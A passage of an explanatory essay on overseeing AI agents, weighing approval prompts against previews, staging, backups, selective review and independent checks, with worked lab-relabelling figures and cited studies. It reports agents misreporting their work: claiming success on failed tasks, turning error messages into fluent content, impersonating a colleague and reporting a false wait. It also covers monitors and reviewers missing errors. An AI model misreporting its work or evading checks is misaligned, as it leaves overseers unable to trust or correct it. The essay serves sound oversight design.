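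The dropped tube is the easiest of these errors to see, but seeing it helps little if the contents were irreplaceable. The misplaced grasp resembles the errors that Lin and colleagues' robot operators mostly caught. The wrong entry is a silent defect, an error that gives no outward signal and passes the ordinary checks. The database accepts 41 because it is the right kind of number for that column.

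Whether a person can see an error also depends on the working arrangements. The biologist sees the drop if she is in the room, but not if she is approving steps by phone from home. Wang and colleagues concluded from 695 incidents that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the model.

In the threshold for sign-off, the catch rate q is the chance of noticing an error in the request, and v is the chance of noticing it later. If the two were independent, a laboratory with q = 0.136 and v = 0.5 would notice about 57 percent of its errors in time (0.136 + 0.864 × 0.5). In practice, q and v tend to fall together, because the fact that would expose the error is often missing both at sign-off and afterward.

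Silent failures seem to make up a large share of agents' failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that about 75 percent of failures in its tests of multi-agent systems were plausible-looking but unusable answers, which people could recognise only by inspecting the output. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated chores in personal apps, where the final database state shows whether the agent did the work. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, the agent reported success in 76 percent of failures. False success was more common on easier tasks because agents declared them finished after a minimal look, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own report that a routine step is done.

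*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks. People found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures by looking at the system's output, while the tests and checks mostly kept passing. In the worst cases, the language model turned an error message into fluent, believable content for the user. This is one person's account of one system, and it can't include failures that nobody noticed.

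### Seventy-one defects that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect that passed the supplied checks in two, and contained an error that made the checks fail in the other two, where a comment pointed to the problem.

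Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants were also reviewing finished work, which gave them far more information than the biologist gets from a request to relabel a rack.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 that the solution met every requirement. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so asking them "Are you sure?" would have revealed almost nothing about whether they had resolved it.

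Most of the participants who missed a defect had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each case progressed.

| Stage reached | Cases | Dropped out since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant checked beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 6 |
| The checking addressed a risk in this particular task | 40 | 25 |
| It produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 |
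| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.

The largest drop-off was between checking the work at all and running a check that could expose the error. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a gym member's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example, asking the agent to check its work, or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero but the code would still bill the charge.

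The biologist could make the same mistake by checking that every new label is straight and legible, since a rack with shifted labels passes that test. Comparing the last tube's new label with its old number would be more useful, because it would reveal a tube skipped anywhere in the rack.

The catch rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 participants (75 percent) resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 (8 percent) resolved a defect in code that combined overlapping class times. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes. Average confidence on that task was still 4.08. The overall 39 percent is an average across six defects, and a different six could have given a very different figure.

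Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of the extra time may have gone into the repair. They spent 62 percent of their time not typing when they found the defect and 43 percent when they missed it, so software that measures attention by keystrokes could misclassify careful reading as absence.

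Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) for the defect they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones.

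Performance improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants saw the results of their first three tasks. A supervisor at work rarely gets this feedback, because no one can tell her about silent defects that no one has found.

A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after it (39 and 40 percent).

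The biologist can't take a value of q from the study. A third of its tasks contained silent defects, far more than in most routine work, which probably made participants more suspicious. But participants had nothing to lose, and one said they had put in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes.

### How engineers rate visibility

Engineers have long considered how visible a problem is when assessing its risk. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process can go wrong and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A higher detection rating means the problem is harder to detect, and a 10 means it is impossible to detect in advance (Wheeler, 2011, *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*).

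The team then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. A failure with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 2 scores 8 × 3 × 2 = 48. If it were much harder to detect, with a detection rating of 9, it would score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216.

*Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign* applies the method to a problem much like the biologist's, handling tissue specimens that surgeons send to pathologists during an operation. Its detection rating reflects the chance of identifying a failure before it reaches the next step or causes harm. Relabelling would score poorly under a definition like this, because the next step may be the discard.

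Critics object to multiplying the ratings. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* points out that the ratings only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A deadly fault and a trivial one can also get the same score. In an example from Quality Digest, one failure scores 10 × 8 × 3 and another 3 × 8 × 10, both 240. Staff would catch almost every instance of the first, but any they missed could kill a customer. The second would usually reach the customer and cause minor annoyance.

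Wheeler recommends sorting failures by severity, then occurrence, then detection. The American and German car industries' joint handbook has also replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority", according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* and VDA QMC (2023). Those tables give severity the most weight and detection the least.

Ranking errors by severity first prevents the absurd ties, but it can give too little weight to visibility. In Wheeler's version, with ratings from 1 to 5, a rare error of severity 4 that everyone would notice always outranks a frequent error of severity 3 that nobody would notice. The frequent error could easily do more damage over a year. Estimated probabilities and costs avoid both problems where a laboratory can get them, because a loss of $200 is twice a loss of $100 and it makes sense to multiply a loss by its probability.

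Reliable ratings are hard to get. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* notes that published analyses often rely on expert consensus to rate severity, occurrence and detection, and shows how a radiotherapy clinic can estimate occurrence and detection from its own quality-control records. Measuring detection seems especially worthwhile, given how confident the programmers were even when they had missed defects.

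### Failures that wait for a test

Safety equipment can be broken for months without anyone noticing. The cut-out on the biologist's heated vessel does nothing on a normal day, so a broken one looks like a working one until the vessel overheats. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of such a hidden failure grows until a test reveals it and someone repairs it.

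Let λ be the rate at which the device fails dangerously and T the time between tests. The chance that it is broken is close to zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one. On average it is

λT / 2,

which is the formula in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*. It assumes that repairs are quick and that the device is rarely needed, at most once a year.

Suppose the cut-out fails once in ten years on average, so λ is 0.1 per year. With a yearly test, the chance that it is broken when the vessel overheats is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5 percent. Testing monthly reduces this to about 0.4 percent.

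This also assumes that every test finds every failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call that overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may be impractical or even dangerous. Suppose the biologist tests the cut-out's switch but not its thermometer. The test finds 80 percent of failures, and the rest stay hidden until she replaces the device after ten years. With yearly tests, the average chance of a hidden failure is about

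0.8 × 0.1 × 1 / 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 14 percent.

Monthly tests reduce this only to about 10 percent. Twelve times as much testing removes about a quarter of the risk, because the test can't detect some failures no matter how often it is repeated. Programmers who kept rerunning the supplied example had the same problem.

### Relabelling without a scanner

In the earlier example, relabelling needed no sign-off because a barcode scanner kept the expected loss to about $1.20, less than the $2 cost of asking.

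Now suppose the laboratory has no scanner, and people notice only half of the labelling errors before the originals are gone. The agent still makes a mistake on 2 percent of racks, a repair still costs $50, and an error that stands still costs $10,000. The expected loss if the agent acts alone is

0.02 × (0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10,000) = $100.50.

The agent is no worse at labelling, but the expected loss is 84 times as high. Whether sign-off helps depends on how many errors the reviewer can catch.

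| Reviewer's catch rate | Loss that sign-off removes | Loss that remains | Worth the $2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent, the earlier invented figure | $90.45 | $10.05 | Yes |
| 13.6 percent, as for Anthropic's testers | $13.67 | $86.83 | Yes |
| 1 percent | $1.01 | $99.49 | No |

The last row may be the most realistic. The testers saw blatantly dangerous commands, while the biologist would see 48 valid labels with no indication of which tube each one will end up on. She might still catch an occasional error, such as the wrong number of labels in the list. Below a catch rate of about 2 percent, her approval is a net loss.

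Hidden errors therefore make the step riskier, and they can also make approval useless. If nobody ever noticed a wrong label afterwards, the expected loss would rise to $200, but a reviewer who caught 1 percent of the errors would save only $2, which is exactly what it cost to ask her. A designer who adds an approval prompt because of the higher risk may end up with the same losses, from errors that a reviewer has approved.

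In the middle row, sign-off passes the test, but the laboratory still expects to lose $86.83 on every rack. The threshold only compares asking for sign-off with not asking, so passing it doesn't mean that anyone should be doing the step this way.

### What becomes of the division

Being able to reverse errors protects the laboratory only when somebody notices them. In the example without a scanner, making repairs free would save 0.02 × 0.5 × $50, or 50 cents a rack. Raising the share of errors that people notice from 50 to 60 percent would save almost $20 a rack. Claude Code and OpenAI's guidance both treat reversible changes leniently. This is reasonable for an edit that stops a program from running, since the programmer soon finds out, but less reasonable for a wrong number in a table, which can go unnoticed. Noticing an error late can be as useless as not noticing it at all, since a laboratory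 that keeps backups for 30 days can't use them to repair an error it discovers on day 45.

Some routine steps need stronger checks than dangerous ones because their errors are harder to see. Heating the vessel could burn someone, but a thermometer measures the temperature throughout. Relabelling seems harmless, but it needs a check whose result would change if the labels were wrong.

The check also has to happen while an error can still be fixed. Suppose the laboratory keeps originals for two weeks after relabelling and compares all its racks with the inventory every four weeks. It then checks only half the racks before discarding their originals, so v is 0.5 even if the comparison never misses an error. Comparing every two weeks, or keeping the originals for four, would cover every rack and cut the expected loss from $100.50 to about $1, without requiring the biologist to approve anything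 beforehand.

If no adequate check exists, giving the step to the person may not solve the problem. Suppose the biologist labels racks by hand and makes half as many mistakes as the agent, but people still notice only half of her mistakes in time. The expected loss is then about $50 a rack. If the new numbering scheme saves only $20 worth of trouble, neither she nor the agent should relabel anything until the laboratory has a scanner. If the scheme is necessary, the agent can apply the labels while the software blocks the discard, so that any error can still be repaired.

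Taken too far, this rule would stop nearly all work, since almost any step could contain an error that nobody would detect. Considering the expected loss limits when the rule applies. An unnoticed spelling mistake in the agent's notes does no harm, so the agent need not wait for a way to detect it. Waiting can also be more dangerous than acting, as with the patient who was running out of apixaban. Her clinician has to decide with the evidence available and arrange a blood test soon afterwards.

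### Could machines see what people miss?

A machine may detect errors that people can't see. A scanner compares 48 labels as reliably at the end of the day as at the beginning, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes detectors trained on records of whether agents had really finished their tasks. For the same amount of human review, the detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge.

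The judges did badly because they treated an agent's confident closing message as evidence that the work was done, but agents write such messages whether or not they succeed. On AppWorld, where agents wrote no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A machine reviewer has an advantage over a person only if it examines better evidence than the agent's own account.

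*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes seven agent systems that wrote or repaired code with known security problems. The researchers confirmed 170 runs, out of 1,030, in which the code passed its tests but was still insecure. In one of these, the agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the call that let an outsider run commands on the computer. Some of the systems used a language model as a reviewer, but it didn't stop the confirmed failures.

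These cases can't show how often the reviewers succeeded, because the 170 exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and corrected. All the systems also used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly small model. But the researchers found candidate cases partly with an ordinary program that scans code for known weaknesses, so a machine could detect many of these flaws when checking for them directly.

Detecting an error is also no use unless it leads to action. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

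*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that query scientific databases and other online services, which sometimes return wrong results without an error message. When the software attached a warning to a suspect result, the agents' stated confidence dropped, but they usually gave a number anyway. When a result carried a warning, telling the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70 to 18 percent. Only having the surrounding program enforce the check worked reliably across models, and even that missed faults that did not violate the checked conditions.

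*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect a larger share of errors to be hidden. The paper is about agents that do safety research on other AI systems. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that people miss. Suppose an agent makes 90 visible errors and 10 hidden ones in 1,000 steps, and training removes 80 of the visible ones. Its error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, but the 10 hidden errors remain and now make up half the total. If the biologist relaxed her checks because her log showed far fewer mistakes, she would be relying on a drop in visible errors alone.

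This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It applies best to work that has no clear standard of correctness. Labels do have a clear standard, so training or a scanner can address labeling errors directly.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI systems built from the same model and data tend to make related mistakes. Suppose the agent mislabels 2 percent of racks, and a second model checking the labels misses 10 percent of errors. If its misses are independent of the agent's mistakes, 0.2 percent of racks keep wrong labels. If it misses half of the agent's errors because it misreads the same images in the same way, and 10 percent of the rest, 1.1 percent do.

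A scanner doesn't read images the way the agent does, but its results can still depend on the agent's work. The scanner compares the labels with the inventory, so someone other than the agent has to be responsible for the inventory. If the agent skipped a tube and then updated the inventory to match the rack, all 48 labels would still pass the scan.

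## What works better than approving every step?

An approval prompt lets the biologist stop a step, but it often shows her little about the step's effects and never helps her undo them. Other arrangements do better on at least one of these counts, and several interrupt her less.

| Arrangement | What she can see | What she can stop | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | The next command | That command | Nothing extra |
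| Approving a plan | The order and purpose of the steps | The whole approach, before work begins | Nothing extra |
| Previewing effects | The items a step would change | That step | Nothing extra |
| Staging changes | The finished result | Its release | Everything, until release |
| Keeping a tested backup | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Damage to whatever the backup covers |
| Reviewing in batches | Many results side by side | Any result not yet released | Nothing extra |
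| Using an independent check | Errors that the check detects | Anything the software holds until the check passes | Nothing extra |

### Approving a plan before work begins

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. It takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. The post containing both figures does not give the number of users or the period covered.

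They may, but a plan also contains more to object to. If people objected to 3 percent of steps, independently of each other, they would object to something in a 16-step plan 39 percent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). The contrast could therefore arise even if people paid no more attention to each step. Approving the plan would still be better, because people would raise the same objections with one interruption instead of 16.

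Approving a plan in advance helps catch errors in the overall approach. If the biologist sees at noon that the agent intends to discard the original tubes at five, she may remember that a collaborator wants half of them, and she can easily change the plan. But she can't tell from the plan that the robot will skip a tube. She also needs software that compares each step with the approved plan and stops the agent if they differ, because otherwise the agent could present one plan and carry out another.

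### Previews, staging and batches

A preview lists what a step would change. "Delete 1,206 customer records from the live database" is much easier to judge than the command that would do it. The software should compute this list from the database, because an agent that has misunderstood a command will also describe it wrongly. A preview shows when the agent intends the wrong change, but not when it makes a mistake in carrying out the step, such as skipping a tube.

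Staging lets the supervisor inspect the agent's finished work before it takes effect. Programmers do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes that stay out of a project's main code until someone accepts them. Anthropic describes an Adobe team whose agents build and check web pages for more than 90 countries, then give engineers pull requests to review. This is a customer example, and Anthropic doesn't say how many errors the engineers caught.

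In the laboratory, the robot could move the original tubes to a holding shelf for two weeks before discarding them. Suppose this costs $5 a rack and 60 percent of mistaken discards come to light in that time, for instance because the collaborator asks for her tubes. With the earlier figures of a 2 percent error rate, a $10,000 loss and a $50 repair, the shelf saves

0.02 × 0.6 × ($10,000 − $50) ≈ $119 a rack.

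Sign-off by a reviewer with the catch rate of Anthropic's testers saved about $27.

The supervisor can also review staged work in batches. If the biologist reads the day's reagent orders together, she can see that twenty orders of $400 add up to $8,000, which she might miss when approving them one at a time. But she can skim a long list as easily as she can click through prompts, so the software should put unusual orders first. Batching doesn't help with steps that have already taken effect or can't wait until evening.

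### Undo that someone has tested

*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) argues that designers focus too much on preventing errors and too little on recovering from them. Its example is a robot that sorts radioactive waste inside a glovebox, a sealed container that people normally reach into through thick gloves. If the robot fails at a task 5 percent of the time, and its attempt to recover also fails 5 percent of the time, only 0.25 percent of tasks (0.05 × 0.05) end in failure.

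These numbers are illustrative and hold only if somebody notices every failure. If the robot and its operator notice only half of them, the failure rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.95), or about 2.6 percent, ten times as high.

Restoring an earlier state is also less useful for agents than it sounds. Wang and colleagues analyzed 95 failed multi-agent runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also warn that a restored agent may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

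Resetting an agent can leave some of the damage it caused in place. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have cleared its mistaken belief but left the account with the wrong name.

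A backup therefore has to cover the systems the agent changes, and the agent must not be able to delete it. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because one token could erase both. Someone should also periodically restore a copy to a spare system and compare it with the original, since people otherwise won't notice that a backup is unreadable until they need it.

### What each party must observe, predict and direct

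A designer still has to choose among these arrangements for each step. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) proposes a method that starts from how people and robots depend on each other. The designer lists the steps and the abilities each one requires, then notes who could perform the step and who could help. For every combination worth supporting, the designer asks what each party must be able to observe about the other and the task, what each must be able to predict about the other's actions, and how each can direct the other.

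The method asks about both parties, which designers of approval prompts often forget to do. For the discard, the answers might be:

| | What the biologist needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Which tubes are in the rack, and whether their labels passed a check | Whether she has promised the tubes to anyone |
| Predict | When the robot will discard the rack | When she will be free to answer a question |
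| Direct | A way to put the rack on hold | A way to ask her for a decision |

The top right entry suggests giving the biologist a simple place to record reservations, which no approval prompt provides. The collaborator's phone call would then be in the records, and the software could refuse the discard by itself.

Johnson's team used coactive design in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot. The team won, which is encouraging, but we can't tell how much of the win was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. The method also helps a designer find what is missing at a step without weighing how much it matters. To decide whether it is worth supplying, the designer still needs to know the probabilities and consequences of the possible outcomes.

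### Separating the proposal from the execution

When an agent discards a rack, proposing the discard, authorising it and carrying it out can be three separate steps. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) builds this separation into a mathematical model of decisions. In the model, a proposal changes nothing by itself. A rule determines how the proposal turns into an action, based on what is proposed, who has authority and how attentive the person is.

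The same proposal can therefore end differently depending on which rule applies. Under their advisory rule, the person carries out the robot's suggestion if she accepts it. Under their authorisation rule, the robot carries it out if she accepts, and she takes control if she refuses. If she is too inattentive for the exchange to work, a recovery rule triggers a safe fallback. A designer can change the authorisation rule without rewriting the description of what each action does.

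The worked example has three bridges, each with an immediate reward or penalty followed by a probable later payoff. The person counts later payoffs at a fifth of their value, while the robot counts them almost in full.

| Bridge | Value to the person | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bridge | 16.6 | 22.9 |
| Bridge with the largest later payoff | 14.7 | 107.0 |
| Robot's preferred bridge | 5.2 | 119.8 |

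When acting alone, the person takes the safe bridge and the robot takes the one it prefers. Crossing the bridge with the largest payoff carries a smaller penalty for the person than for the robot. If the robot proposes that bridge and the person accepts and crosses it, the long-run value is about 132. Proposing it is better than full autonomy if the person accepts more than about 90 percent of the time. The average value is 126 when the person accepts 95 percent of the time and 40 when the person accepts 20 percent of the time.

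In this example the proposal is good, so a person who accepted everything without reading would get the best score. The example shows the harm inattention does when it leads people to refuse good advice. Anthropic's testers had the opposite problem of accepting bad requests. Shekhar and colleagues tested their model only in a simulated grid world, where attention is a number from 1 to 5.

The separation is still useful in practice, because it shows that conditions can change between authorising an action and executing it. Suppose the biologist authorises discarding rack 12 at three o'clock and a colleague puts other tubes in the rack at four. If her approval covers "discard rack 12", the robot destroys the new tubes. The approval should cover a specific list of tubes, and the robot's control program should rescan the rack just before acting and stop if the tubes don't match the list.

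### Sending a person only the doubtful cases

A supervisor has more time for each case if the software sends her only the ones most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review this takes. Sixteen AI systems were given 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold went to human review, and the rest were accepted without review.

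The reliability of the combined system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers that stand without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the chance that the reviewer gets a case right. The researchers chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to be at least 76 percent reliable even at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty.

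| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the answers that stood | about 78% | about 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which it qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The third row follows from the formula and the other reported figures. The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to reach the same target. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so a lower share of its errors escaped review. Across the 16 systems, overall accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

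Chatrath and colleagues had no human reviewers in their study. They assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of cases right, and whether the systems qualify depends on that assumption. By a rough calculation, if reviewers corrected only 13.6 percent of the errors sent to them, the same share that Anthropic's testers caught, both systems would be about 75 percent reliable and miss the target.

The exact percentages also depend on where the thresholds fall. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and had a more informative confidence signal, but 61.9 percent of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9 percent for MiniMax-M3. This was because the nearest threshold available for Qwen-3.7-Plus was much stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence levels and could qualify only by sending every case to a person.

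A more basic weakness of selective review is that it misses the errors the system is confident about. About 16 percent of the Sonnet 5 answers that stood were wrong. These errors made up about 11 percent of all its answers, and nobody would look at them. A laboratory that reviews only the doubtful racks should therefore also check a random sample of the others.

### Evidence from a check the agent did not write

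Reviewers can judge work much better when they have stronger evidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked when weaker AI models can judge the work of stronger coding agents. Their main data were 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in public Python projects. The projects' official tests showed that 101 attempts were defective, most often because the code left out something it needed to do.

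Such omissions are hard to find by reading. In one case the agent had to make a program reject anything except true or false. The new code checked whether the value was in (True, False), which looks right. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepted 1.

Six AI reviewers judged 122 of the attempts twice. The first time, they saw the changed code, the requirements and a list of possible omissions that nobody had checked. The second time, they also learned how the code had done on the official tests. Three of the six show the range of results:

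| Reviewer | Unchecked evidence: defects caught | Unchecked evidence: good work rejected | Official test results: defects caught | Official test results: good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When given the test results, five of the six models caught more defects and rejected less good work. The smallest model, Llama, did better than a model nine times its size.

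Real deployments lack this evidence, because nobody has written an official test for new work. The official tests also determined which attempts counted as correct, so the reviewers had something close to the answer key. Guo and colleagues therefore treat these scores as an upper limit.

They then built a version that did not need official tests. It first looked for errors that the new code had introduced, then had a language model write a test. The test counted only if it failed on the old code, which showed that it could detect the missing behaviour. Unresolved cases went to Llama. This version caught 76 percent of defects but rejected 66 percent of the good work.

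Most of those wrong rejections came from Llama, but the generated tests were weak too. Code that passed one was correct only 30 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for all attempts, so a pass meant very little. A failure was more informative, because 82 percent of the code that failed was defective.

The biologist can apply the same rule to her own checks. Before relying on a label check, she should try it on a rack with one tube deliberately skipped. If the rack passes, she needs a different check.

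An independent reviewer can also fail without anyone noticing. Xu and Chen (2026) report in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* that their software had previously recorded a review as complete even when the reviewer received only 1 percent of the material, so a report of "no problems found" should state what the reviewer received. When Xu and Chen had agents from two companies review each other's finished answers, the agents found something important in 8 of 20. Another model judged what counted as important, and with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent.

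### When should the supervisor take back control?

All these arrangements divide the work in advance, but the right division can change during a task. Yan and colleagues model a supervisor who can direct the work herself with AI assistance or leave it to an autonomous agent. While she is in charge, she also chooses how carefully to check. In the model, her time, checking, each handover and damage from errors all reduce the value she gets from the project.

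The central assumption is that errors cluster, as they seemed to in the coding agents' records, and that the effect of each error fades. In a simplified example, an agent has a 1 percent chance of error at each step. Each error adds 9 percentage points to that chance, and this increase halves every 20 steps. The chance is 10 percent just after a first error, 5.5 percent after 20 steps without another, and about 2 percent after 60. A second error five steps after the first would raise it to about 18 percent. The supervisor should then take over if the extra expected damage outweighs the drawbacks of using her time and handing over control, and return control once the risk has faded enough.

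Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these choices in a simulation. The scores below combine benefits and costs in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

| Policy | Starting with the agent in control | Starting with the person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, using the history of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switch, without the memory of when errors occurred | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |

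Switching control between the agent and the supervisor using a memory of recent errors worked better than leaving either in control throughout. Without that memory, a supervisor who started in control would have done better never to delegate.

The best division depended heavily on the assumptions. The person was in control 0.9 percent of the time when the clustering effect was at half its normal strength and the agent started in control, 46 percent at normal strength, and 74 percent at one and a half times normal strength. Raising the fixed cost of her time from three quarters of its normal value to five quarters cut her share from 76 to 14 percent. A laboratory can't use any of these percentages, but the directions of the changes make sense.

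The model also assumes that checking makes one error less likely to lead to another and that all errors are noticed promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let errors accumulate before the supervisor takes over, which might make continuous supervision more valuable. The problem is worse for errors that are never noticed. If the robot skips a tube and nobody notices, the model treats the following hour as error-free and recommends giving the agent more freedom.

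The model is also not meant for emergencies. The supervisor sets how urgently control should change hands, and the handover then happens after a random delay. At a rate of 0.5 per minute, the average wait is two minutes, but 8 percent of handovers take longer than five, so an overheating vessel still needs an automatic cut-out.

### What experienced users change

As people gain experience with an agent, they already tend to approve fewer steps individually and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, citing Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share exceeds 40 percent among users with 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5 percent to 9 percent of turns.

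The two changes are consistent with each other. A user who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing a request, so she has little reason to interrupt until she turns the prompts off and interrupting becomes the only way to stop it. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving actions beforehand to supervising Claude while it works.

This doesn't show that their supervision is better. An interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible step, and the 9 percent rate doesn't measure how many errors people missed. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learned the product.

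The new arrangement can be reasonable for an experienced programmer. Someone who has watched hundreds of sessions may recognise when Claude is going wrong, at least if the error eventually becomes visible.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Extending an agent's autonomy after a good record uses evidence from the actual job and frees the supervisor from steps that rarely need her. But the record contains only the errors that somebody found.

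Suppose the agent has relabelled 1,000 racks and nobody has found a mistake. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the upper limit on its error rate, with 95 percent confidence, is about 3 / 1,000, or 0.3 percent. If people find only a share d of the errors, the upper limit is about 3 / (1,000 × d).

| Share of errors that people find | Highest error rate that fits the clean record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
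| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |

An agent that mislabels 2 percent of racks would make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 racks. If people find one mistake in a hundred, there is an 82 percent chance that they find none of the 20 and the agent's record looks perfect.

A few good checks provide better evidence than many poor ones. If the biologist picks 150 racks at random, compares every tube with a reliable independent record and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 2 percent. That is stronger evidence than finding no errors in 1,000 racks with checks that catch only a tenth of them. She can also estimate d by planting errors. If a colleague puts 20 mislabelled dummy racks through the usual process and people notice four, they probably find about a fifth of the real errors too.

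Granting autonomy can also make the agent seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the laboratory used to check every rack and found 18 errors in 1,000 racks. If it now checks one rack in ten, it will find about two errors in the next 1,000, even though the agent hasn't improved. The laboratory therefore has to log how many racks it checks, and should judge the agent by errors per checked rack.

A record applies only to the conditions that produced it. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. An update to the underlying model can suddenly change the errors the agent makes, so the biologist should restore the stricter checks until she has tested the new version. If she installs a scanner, she can give the agent more freedom with the labels as soon as she has confirmed that the scanner detects a skipped tube,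 because she no longer has to infer that the labels are right from a long period without reported errors.
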